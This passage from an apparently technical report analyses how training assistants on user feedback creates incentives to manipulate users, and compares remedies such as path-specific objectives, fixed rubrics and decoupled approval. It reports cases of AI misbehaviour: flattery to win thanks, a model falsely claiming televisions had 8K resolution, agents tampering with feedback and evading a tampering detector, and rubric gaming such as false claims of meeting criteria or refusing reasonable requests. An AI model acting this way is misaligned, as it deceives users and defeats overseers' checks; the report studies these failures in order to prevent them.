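In the moving-schedule example this does no harm, because the reply alone determines whether the schedule gets repaired. A spreadsheet formula that works only some of the time is a harder case. The user's message should respond to the formula they actually got, while their mood should be what it would have been after the default reply's formula. To work out that mood, the developer would have to know whether the default formula would have worked for the same user. Using the mood from before the reply avoids this question, but assumes the mood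 would otherwise have stayed the same.

Cutting the arrow from T to Z also removes the reward for a user's relief at having a problem solved, although most developers would be glad to have caused that relief.

The calculation is easier with simulated users because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a designer can assume the independence it requires. They add that milder assumptions sometimes give upper and lower limits on the effect. If a language model plays the user, a developer could generate the mood in one step and the message in another, giving the second step the natural mood and the real task result (this report's suggestion). The score would be only as realistic as the simulated link between moods and messages.

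### Swords and maces

Armstrong and Gorman argue that this kind of redesign can fail even when the diagram is correct. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that they lost because of the weapon and buy one. To stop its matchmaking system from exploiting this, the company rewards the system for the purchases the player would make with their original ranking of the weapons, all else being equal.

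The phrase "everything else being equal" causes the trouble. Armstrong and Gorman compare it to a partial derivative, which has meaning only once we know which other variables stay fixed. In the game, one of those variables is the player's skill.

Scoring the reply as if the user's state had not changed works in the first example. A player can buy a plain longsword or a flashy, more expensive sword, and knows at the start that they are equally good. The system picks an opponent who uses one of the two swords. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy sword also makes the player overrate it. When the prediction uses the player's original ranking of the swords, the predicted purchase is the cheaper longsword after either match, so the system has no reason to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

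The next version of the example replaces the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. Players who lose to a mace start learning to use one, so the choice of opponent now changes their skill as well as their ranking.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill learned | Ranking used | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | original | longsword |
| Mace | mace | changed | mace |
| Mace | mace | original | never observed |

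The redesigned reward depends on the last row, where two predictors that fit all the data equally well can disagree. If the predictor has learned that players buy whatever they rank highest, it predicts a longsword and the redesign works. If it has learned that players buy the weapon they know how to use, it predicts a mace, and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces.

Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem whenever the protected variable shares information with another variable, because the other variable can then serve as a proxy for it. A system that never saw the rankings would still learn that mace skills correlate with expensive purchases. Adding the rankings might weaken that association, but they see no general reason why it would disappear.

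More data may not solve the problem. A few players might learn to use the mace without changing their ranking, but they would probably be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then apply what it learned from the artist to everyone.

### The replies to the objection

In the comments under *Counterfactual control incentives*, a member of the group that developed the incentive diagrams agreed that an agent with no incentive to control a variable can still influence it as a side effect, especially when that variable and the utility are statistically dependent. The group had recently renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer.

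The reply was that the danger goes beyond side effects. When two variables share information, an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected one, so the redesign doesn't do what its designers intended. The group's member accepted that there might be subtleties.

Both points seem right (own analysis), because the theorem applies to the objective as the diagram defines it, with a correct prediction of what the player would buy, while the objection concerns a predictor learned from data. If that predictor relies on skill, the system has an incentive to control skill, which the diagram allows, and every change in skill comes with a change in the ranking. Carey and colleagues warned in the original proposal that a missing incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy.

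The commenter with the panda example suggested protecting skill as well as ranking. The predictor would then use the player's original skill and original ranking, a combination that does occur in the data. But protecting more and more variables weakens the system's ability to increase purchases, and the commenter remarked that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result. The moving schedule has the same limit, since holding fixed everything the user thinks and feels leaves no training signal.

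### A survey that is sometimes wrong

In the moving-schedule example, the missing row isn't a problem if the developer knows each user's mood. About 10% of users are uneasy after flattery and 40% are content after honesty, so every combination of reply and mood occurs. The problem returns if the developer measures mood imperfectly (own derivation).

Suppose a survey asks users whether they are content, and the recorded answer is wrong with the same probability for everyone. The developer estimates how often users write thanks for each combination of reply and recorded answer, then scores both replies as if half of the recorded answers had been "content".

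| Share of wrong answers | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 50% (no information) | 0.65 | 0.75 |

When slightly more than 11% of the survey's answers are wrong, flattery is again the best reply. For example, if 90 of 100 flattered users are content and the survey is wrong 20% of the time, it records 18 content users and 8 uneasy ones as uneasy. Most of the users recorded as uneasy are therefore content and write thanks, which the predictor attributes to the reply. The flattering text stands in for the part of the mood that the survey missed, much as mace skills can stand in for the ranking.

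An error rate above 11% seems easy to reach in a survey about something as vague as mood. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but whatever the numbers, a less accurate survey brings the scores closer to those of ordinary training. A developer could correct for a known error rate, but finding that rate would require measuring some users more reliably.

### The barging task

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two simulations where the designer can see the whole state. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river. The agent can take the long way, try the short way, or push the person into the river.

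| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | reward 1, task ends | reward 1, task ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, task ends |
| Barge | person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and have the agent plan as if the person will stay where they are. In that calculation, the short way earns nothing even if the agent barges, so it takes the long way and collects 1.

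A second reward, used only to evaluate the agents, includes a penalty of 11 for barging. The ordinary agent scores −1 on it and the path-specific agent scores 1. In a task this simple, a designer could add the penalty to the agents' own reward, but path-specific objectives are meant for states where nobody can write down the right penalty.

The path-specific agent still responds to the person's position. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. In another version, the agent took a random action 10% of the time and sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then used the open path and earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 with the hidden penalty included.

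An assistant trained in this way could likewise adapt to a user's mood without an incentive to create it (own comparison). If a user arrives cheerful, the assistant might bring up a second problem with the moving schedule that a discouraged user wouldn't want to discuss yet. But the objective also gives no incentive to undo damage, so the agent in the simulation has no reason to pull the person out of the river. Similarly, if an assistant's earlier flattery has left someone overconfident, and confidence is part of the protected state, the assistant gets no reward for correcting it.

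### The recommender simulation

In the second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reused the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. As in the original, seeing an article increases the user's interest in its topic, and good recommendations make the user more loyal.

The designers had to decide which of these effects to allow. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as ordinary, assuming that a service may win regular visitors by serving them well but shouldn't try to change what they like. Population-based training again replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best.

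The path-specific correction applied to the scores used for this selection. Each version calculated how well a recommender would have done if users' interests had developed naturally:

- With the fixed state, interests stayed as they were at the start.
- With the policy baseline, they developed as they would under random recommendations.
- With the state baseline, each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular with them at every step.

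Across 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three corrections slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before, as the designers intended. The corrections added less than 15% to training time.

Users' interests still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random. An accurate recommender adds to this drift without any incentive to do so, because it shows people more of what they already like.

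Farquhar and colleagues found that context swapping, the remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, mainly slowed learning at first, which made it seem to reduce drift as well. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up greater. They explain that swapping can only weaken the incentive, because each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced, and because the environments become less alike over time and stop being good substitutes for one another.

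The experiment suggests that developers comparing versions of an assistant should correct the comparison measure as well as the training reward (own inference). It doesn't show how well this would work with people. The simulation has a list of each user's interests and can recalculate the clicks for any other list, while the developer of a chat assistant has only messages and perhaps a survey.

### When unintended influence is harmless

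Removing an incentive is enough for safety only if the delicate state is stable. Users' interests in the news simulation aren't stable, because side effects alone change them. Farquhar and colleagues compare this requirement to the difference between safety and security in computing. If a program makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work, the work is safe because they are unlikely to type that by accident, but it isn't secure because an attacker can easily type it too. Path-specific objectives suit states like this, which withstand ordinary behaviour but not a deliberate attempt to change them.

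They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for political beliefs and also for systems that can be isolated, such as the code that computes a reward. But they regard it as an empirical question and a matter of degree. If an action can harm something when taken deliberately, the same action can also harm it when taken for another reason.

In one of their examples, the content that most interests a user also happens to be radicalizing. A recommender that maximizes interest would show it even with no incentive to change the user's views. They call this an incentivized side effect. It resembles the situation Armstrong and Gorman describe, since in both cases the delicate state and the reward share information.

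Reliance on an assistant may be unstable in the same way, even if every reply is honest (own example). In Oberman's model of advice, suppose that each reliable answer moves a person 2% of the remaining way towards following all of the assistant's advice, and that reliance doesn't fade. Someone who starts by following a fifth of the advice follows about 71% of it after fifty answers. A path-specific objective that protects reliance doesn't reward the assistant for this change, but it doesn't slow the change, because the assistant is still rewarded for solving the user's problems, and the useful answers that solve them also increase reliance.

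## Scoring with feedback the reply could not have shaped

A path-specific objective starts from the user's message and then has to estimate and remove the effect of their mood, which is difficult. A developer can avoid that estimate by taking the reward from a source that the reply doesn't influence through the user, such as criteria written before the reply or an automatic check of the result.

### Criteria that exist before the reply

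Suppose the user with the moving schedule says at the start that the van must come after the keys and that the move must stay within a budget. A program can compare the dates and add up the costs, or a language model can judge the reply against these two requirements, C. The diagram then has arrows to the reward from A, C and T, but none from the user's state Z or the next message M.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe many methods that score replies against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. A common form of the reward is

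R = Σ w_k · s(c_k, H, A),

where s is the score of the reply on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. If the dates have a weight of 0.7 and the budget 0.3, a flattering reply that leaves a cheap but impossible schedule unchanged gets 0.3, however pleased the user is with it (own example).

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that writes a separate checklist for each instruction. Each item should cover a single aspect of the reply and be objective enough to verify automatically, partly because rewarding a bad reply by mistake often harms reinforcement learning more than failing to reward a good one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), training on such lists clearly outperformed training on overall ratings and did at least as well as training on rewards based on a reference answer. Those comparisons measured the quality of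 the replies, so the argument that the method gives less reason to manipulate users rests on the causal influence diagram.

Some rubric methods don't meet the diagram's condition because they rewrite the criteria during training. Shan and Shao give an example in which "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became a criterion that specified the correct answer, 144. The new criterion was easier to verify, but they warn that updating the criteria and the model together can create feedback loops. If the updates use people's reactions, there is again a path from a reply through the user to the reward for a later reply.

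### Why it takes two cuts

Even if nobody rewrites the criteria for the current reply, that reply can affect what the user asks for next. The first reply can change the user's state so that the user writes a less demanding request, which the second reply meets more easily. In the two-turn diagram, this is the path A1 → Z1 → M1 → H2 → C2 → R2, which a one-turn objective removes.

The following result is this report's own derivation. Suppose a developer makes two changes to next-message training:

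1. The reward for each reply depends only on the reply, the task result and criteria that existed before the reply.
2. Each reply gets credit only for the reward of its own turn.

The only utility node for the first reply is then R1, whose parents are the reply A1, C1 and T1. The task result T1 depends on the reply and the history H1. C1 and H1 both came before the reply, so no arrow leads from the reply to either of them. The reply therefore has two directed paths to the reward, A1 → R1 and A1 → T1 → R1, and neither passes through the user's state. By the path criterion, the first reply has no instrumental control incentive on Z1 or on any later state of the user. The same argument applies to every turn.

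Neither change is enough alone, as the paths that remain show.

| Source of the reward | Later rewards count | One-turn objective |
|---|---|---|
| User's next message | A1 → Z1 → M1 → R1, and paths to R2 | A1 → Z1 → M1 → R1 |
| Criteria fixed before the reply | A1 → Z1 → M1 → H2 → C2 → R2, among others | none through the user's state |

The path in the upper right cell makes flattery optimal in the moving-schedule example. For the lower left cell, take an example with invented numbers, and suppose the assistant can either just repair the schedule or repair it and add that detailed instructions are rarely worth the trouble. The plain repair passes the user's check with probability 0.90. The other reply spends less space on the repair and passes with probability 0.85. A user who got the plain repair next sends a request with three requirements, which the assistant meets with probability 0.60.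 A user discouraged by the added remark sends a request with only one requirement, which the assistant meets with probability 0.90.

Over two turns, the discouraging reply earns a total reward of 1.75 and the plain reply earns 1.50. The discouraging reply's total would fall to 1.45 if the user's state, Z1, were what it would have been after the plain reply, so there is an incentive to control it. With a one-turn objective, the plain reply is optimal, earning 0.90 against 0.85 for the discouraging reply.

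The result depends on several assumptions:

- The judge that applies the criteria doesn't read the user's later messages, and the developer doesn't update it on them during the round.
- The user's state doesn't affect the task result. If the check is whether the van really came after the keys, the user first has to phone the removal company, and a reply can raise its reward by making them anxious enough to call. Checking the dates in the written schedule avoids this.
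- The turn ends before the user reacts. If the assistant sends progress reports and the user can change the criteria while it works, an early report can influence the criteria for the same reward.
- The developer doesn't choose between versions of the assistant by how many checks they pass over a whole conversation, since that would favour the discouraging version.

Even when these assumptions hold, training may reward today's reply because weeks of discouragement have led the user to make easier requests, just as it may reward a reply because earlier flattery left the user in a good mood. Comparing several replies to the same request, under the same criteria, should prevent this because an easy request raises all their scores (own inference).

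### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Some tasks have no criteria that anyone can write down in advance, so a person has to judge. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose asking the person about a different action from the one that the agent carried out. At each step the procedure is:

1. The agent observes the situation s.
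2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy π, an action a to carry out and a query k.
3. It carries out a, which may corrupt the feedback.
4. The person says how much they approve of k, and the agent receives a possibly corrupted version of that answer.
5. Training makes k more likely if the approval is high. It leaves a alone.

The feedback covers the long-term consequences of an action, so training uses only the current step. Write δ(s, k) for the person's true approval and c for the corruption that the action a causes. If c is added to the feedback equally for every query, the average update is

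E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k|s)].

The last term splits into two factors because the agent drew a and k independently. The second is zero because raising the probability of some actions lowers that of others by the same total. The corruption therefore cancels out on average, and the expected update is the same as with honest feedback.

In a conversational version, suppose a user in a neutral mood would rate an honest reply 0.70 and a flattering one 0.60, and that being flattered raises every rating the user gives by 0.30 (own example). If the user rates the reply they received, flattery earns 0.90 and honesty 0.70. If they instead rate a second, independently drawn reply, and the assistant flatters with probability p, an honest reply averages 0.70 + 0.30p and a flattering one 0.60 + 0.30p, so honesty scores 0.10 higher at every value of p.

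The guarantee fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically when the query is about those same actions. Flattery may well be one. If a flattered user adds 0.40 to the score when judging flattery but 0.20 when judging honesty, honesty leads by 0.10 − 0.20p, where p is the probability that the assistant flatters. Training then favours honesty only while the assistant flatters less than half the time (own derivation). Uesato and colleagues suspect the method can still work if such actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work.

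The path criterion gives the same answer only if the diagram treats the query as the decision. The action the agent executes still affects the feedback, and the same policy chooses both the query and that action. A search for the policy with the highest observed approval would therefore still find the one that corrupts the feedback. Decoupled approval avoids this because its update gives the executed action no credit, so the protection comes from the training algorithm rather than the feedback itself.

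### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world for studying tampering. An agent in a room collected small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. It received feedback through pairs of blocks, with the distance between the blocks in a pair representing the feedback's value. The agent could change its own feedback by moving the blocks.

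| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
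| True rewards, which the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agents that learned from approval of their own actions ignored later rewards, much as an agent with a one-turn objective would. They didn't seek out the blocks, but when they passed some they threw them to raise their feedback. Decoupling removed most of this remaining tampering. With policy gradients, the decoupled agents tampered no more often than an agent that gained nothing by it and presumably knocked the blocks by accident.

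In the Q-learning version, the agent queries some actions more often than others, so training has to correct for how often each action is queried. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19% with the same feedback.

The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. It turned back and forth between two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval didn't require anyone to recognise tampering.

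The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people. Uesato and colleagues caution against generalizing from how well the approval agents did without decoupling, since their performance depends on whether they encounter opportunities to tamper on the way to the goal. In a chat, every reply is such an opportunity, because it reaches the person who gives the feedback (own inference).

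### What a chat version would need

The user's next message is a reaction to the reply they received, so it can't serve directly as approval of a different reply. The assistant would have to ask for a separate rating, but a user who reads a flattering candidate in order to rate it is flattered by reading it. This reopens the path from the query through the user's state to the feedback. The apple room doesn't have this problem, because someone can judge a description of throwing a block without the block moving (own analysis).

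The developer could show users only a neutral description, such as "a reply that points out a clash between two dates", and ask whether they would want such a reply. Users would then have to judge a reply they haven't read. Uesato and colleagues note a similar drawback even in their setting, since a supervisor has to imagine the consequences of an action nobody took.

Flattery can also reinforce itself in the hint method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, even when the method compares all candidate replies against the same message, because praise for being encouraging may favour encouraging candidates (own comparison).

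### Learning wishes that the agent cannot change

Another approach treats the user's feedback as evidence about what they want, not as the thing to maximize. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. Write μ for a possible environment, h for the history of actions and observations, and R here for a reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if

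P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments. The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but can't change which reward function belongs to that environment.

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Rewards are easier to get in banking, 10 against 1 for medicine. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor, the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask, and the paper calls the process riggable.

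Some processes fall between these: the agent can influence them, but their expected result is the same whatever it does. In one example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function remains equally likely, but the agent prefers the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. An assistant could similarly use leading questions to change what individual users say they want without changing the average mix of wishes, so checking that mix wouldn't show that each user's wishes were their own (own inference).

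Direct learning is one of two ways to build an uninfluenceable process that Everitt and colleagues analyse. The reward depends on the user's real wishes, Θ*, which the agent never observes, and the agent uses the user's data only to estimate them. They prove that the agent's only possible incentive to influence the data is to make them more informative about Θ*. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that knows the user's correction is trustworthy goes to get it as soon as possible, unlike the agent that ignores changes to its reward function.

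The proof relies on the three assumptions behind current-reward-function optimization, adapted from the reward function to the data. The designer also has to specify how likely each message is, given what the user wants (Θ*) and what the agent did. The agent can't learn these probabilities from experience because nobody records Θ*.

A mistake in the designer's assumptions about feedback could bring flattery back. Suppose the assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want encouragement or accuracy, and 80% of flattered users praise it for being encouraging, whichever they want. The praise is then no evidence of what they want. But if the designer assumes that only 10% of users who want accuracy would praise it this way, the praise makes the assistant 89% sure that the user wants encouragement (own example). A system trained by trial and error on its own estimates would then gain by flattering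 people.

The other design scores the agent's actions with the reward function that feedback would have produced if a fixed, safe policy had been acting. For an assistant, the safe policy might be an older model that gives plain replies. The agent predicts this reward function. Designers don't have to specify how a user's wishes turn into messages, as long as feedback works the same way under both policies and the agent can learn how it works.

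A developer might approximate this by giving some randomly chosen users only the plain assistant, and using only that group to learn what users want (own suggestion). The trained assistant's replies couldn't reach those users. But the developer would need to learn the group's requirements rather than their reactions, since a reward model fitted to reactions still favours flattery.

Both designs still give the assistant an incentive to gather information. That is often useful, since an assistant that needs the date for the keys should ask for it. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might also interrogate a user forcefully to learn their preferences. A one-turn objective would remove the incentive to gather information that helps only with later replies, including the incentive to ask the harmless question about the keys.

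### When the wishes themselves can change

Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that learn a fixed, intended task. Their methods stop the agent from corrupting the record of what the user wants, but a conversation can also change what the user wants. Changing a person's beliefs or wishes in ways the developer didn't intend is sometimes called belief tampering.

The diagram can allow for changes in the user's wishes if Θ* is replaced with Θ*_t, the user's wishes at step t, and a reply can affect the next value. Direct learning then has the path A1 → Θ*_2 → R2. For example, an assistant could persuade the user in the moving-schedule example that a night without a home would be an adventure, and the flawed schedule would then meet the user's wishes. The assistant's estimate could be accurate and the user's feedback sincere, so a check for corrupted data would find nothing.

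An agent that plans for changes to its reward function has a different reason to influence the user's beliefs. If the present reward function favours short answers and the user might later ask for more detailed ones, the agent gains by convincing the user that detail is a waste of time, which it can do without modifying the reward function itself.

Scoring each reply by the wishes the user had beforehand closes both paths, provided that later rewards don't count. So does the counterfactual method, since the wishes under the safe policy don't depend on the agent's replies. However, the developer has to predict how a particular person's wishes would have developed in conversations that never happened. A comparison group gives an average, which may be far from the wishes of people whose minds change easily.

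### A separate person who reads the reply

Suppose the developer asks an evaluator other than the user to judge each reply, and let E be the evaluator's state after reading it. If the evaluator doesn't see the user's next message, no path leads through Z to the reward. There is a new path A → E → R, so an incentive to control the evaluator replaces the incentive to control the user (own derivation). Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the same point about predictions. Whether the user or a separate evaluator gives the rating, the assistant can influence what that person expects to happen, because their expectations depend on the conversation they have read.

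The change can still help, because a reader has less at stake in the moving schedule and more reason to compare the dates. Suppose the reader compares them with probability q, and then always approves the honest reply and rejects the flattering one. Otherwise, the reader responds as the user would, approving the honest reply 65% of the time and the flattering one 75%. The expected rewards are 0.65 + 0.35q for the honest reply and 0.75(1 − q) for the flattering one. The honest reply has the higher expected reward once the reader compares the dates more than about 9% of the time (own numbers). The incentive to control the reader's state remains, and a mistake that is harder to spot would leave more room to exploit it.

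Since the same text goes to both people, wording that wins over the reader may also mislead the user. This would be a side effect, but it could be just as large. A language model used in place of the reader has no mood for the reply to affect, but training can still produce wording that the model scores too highly.

### Judging after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tried to make a judge's rating harder to influence by showing the judge what happened next. In their main setting, an assistant advised a simulated shopper who couldn't see all the products' features. The shopper chose whether to buy, a language model simulated the outcome, and the shopper compared two assistants only after seeing it. The simulation can leave out the conversation, so the assistant can't make a bad purchase turn out better by describing it well.

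Liang and colleagues also trained a model on ratings given before the outcome. As training progressed, satisfaction rose while the real value to the simulated user fell. The model learned, for example, to claim falsely that televisions had the 8K resolution a shopper needed. In a study with 200 people, the researchers then compared versions of Llama-3-8B trained in the two ways. They scored value as −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

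| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received almost the same ratings before the outcome, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

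This method fails the path criterion (own analysis) because the reply still affects the user's beliefs, which affect the purchase, which affects the rating. The user also remembers the conversation when giving the rating, so a pleasant mood can still raise it. But a false belief now tends to lower the reward. With the moving schedule, flattery would stop being optimal if a simulation of the van arriving at a locked house made flattery less likely than honesty to earn thanks.

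The method works best when the harm is an outcome that someone can simulate. A simulation can show whether a television has the required resolution, but it might not show a user's growing reliance on the assistant or inflated opinion of their own plans.

### What fixed criteria cost

Users often discover what they want by reading a reply. Someone who sees the repaired schedule may realise that they forgot to mention the piano. Under fixed criteria, a message pointing this out doesn't affect the reward for the reply that prompted it. Such corrections were common in the WildChat messages that Jin and colleagues classified, so fixed criteria could exclude a considerable amount of feedback.

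The user's correction can still become a criterion for the next reply. The assistant would learn to include the piano once the user has mentioned it, but it would get no reward for asking about large items beforehand. A criterion that applies to every request, such as asking about important missing details, could restore part of that reward.

Old criteria can also be wrong. A user who learns that the keys will come a day late may reasonably change the date of the van, and an assistant that works for hours on the original request would continue towards the wrong date. With uninfluenceable methods, this problem can persist. Everitt and colleagues note that a direct learner may ignore a correction it wrongly judges uninformative, and a counterfactual agent may ignore one that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. They suggest letting the user replace the whole learning process,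 and having the agent plan as if this won't happen so that it has no reason to resist.

Narrow checks create a different kind of error. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, training on checklist completion sometimes led models to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The method therefore adds a requirement for every reply, which includes addressing the request directly. Shan and Shao list similar failures, such as padding a reply to seem complete, refusing reasonable requests to score well on safety, and claiming to meet a criterion without meeting it.

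The wording of a criterion can stay the same while its application changes, for example when the developer updates the judge. Shan and Shao propose scoring a fixed set of replies at intervals and measuring how strongly the new scores correlate with the original ones. Nobody has yet tested how well this works.

A check also has no effect on anything it doesn't cover. If a reply repairs the moving schedule and calls the user a brilliant organiser, it passes the date check just as a plain repair does. Training on this check neither rewards nor penalises the praise, so a model that already flatters people may continue to do so. A developer can penalise empty praise by adding a criterion against it, if the judge can tell it from deserved praise.
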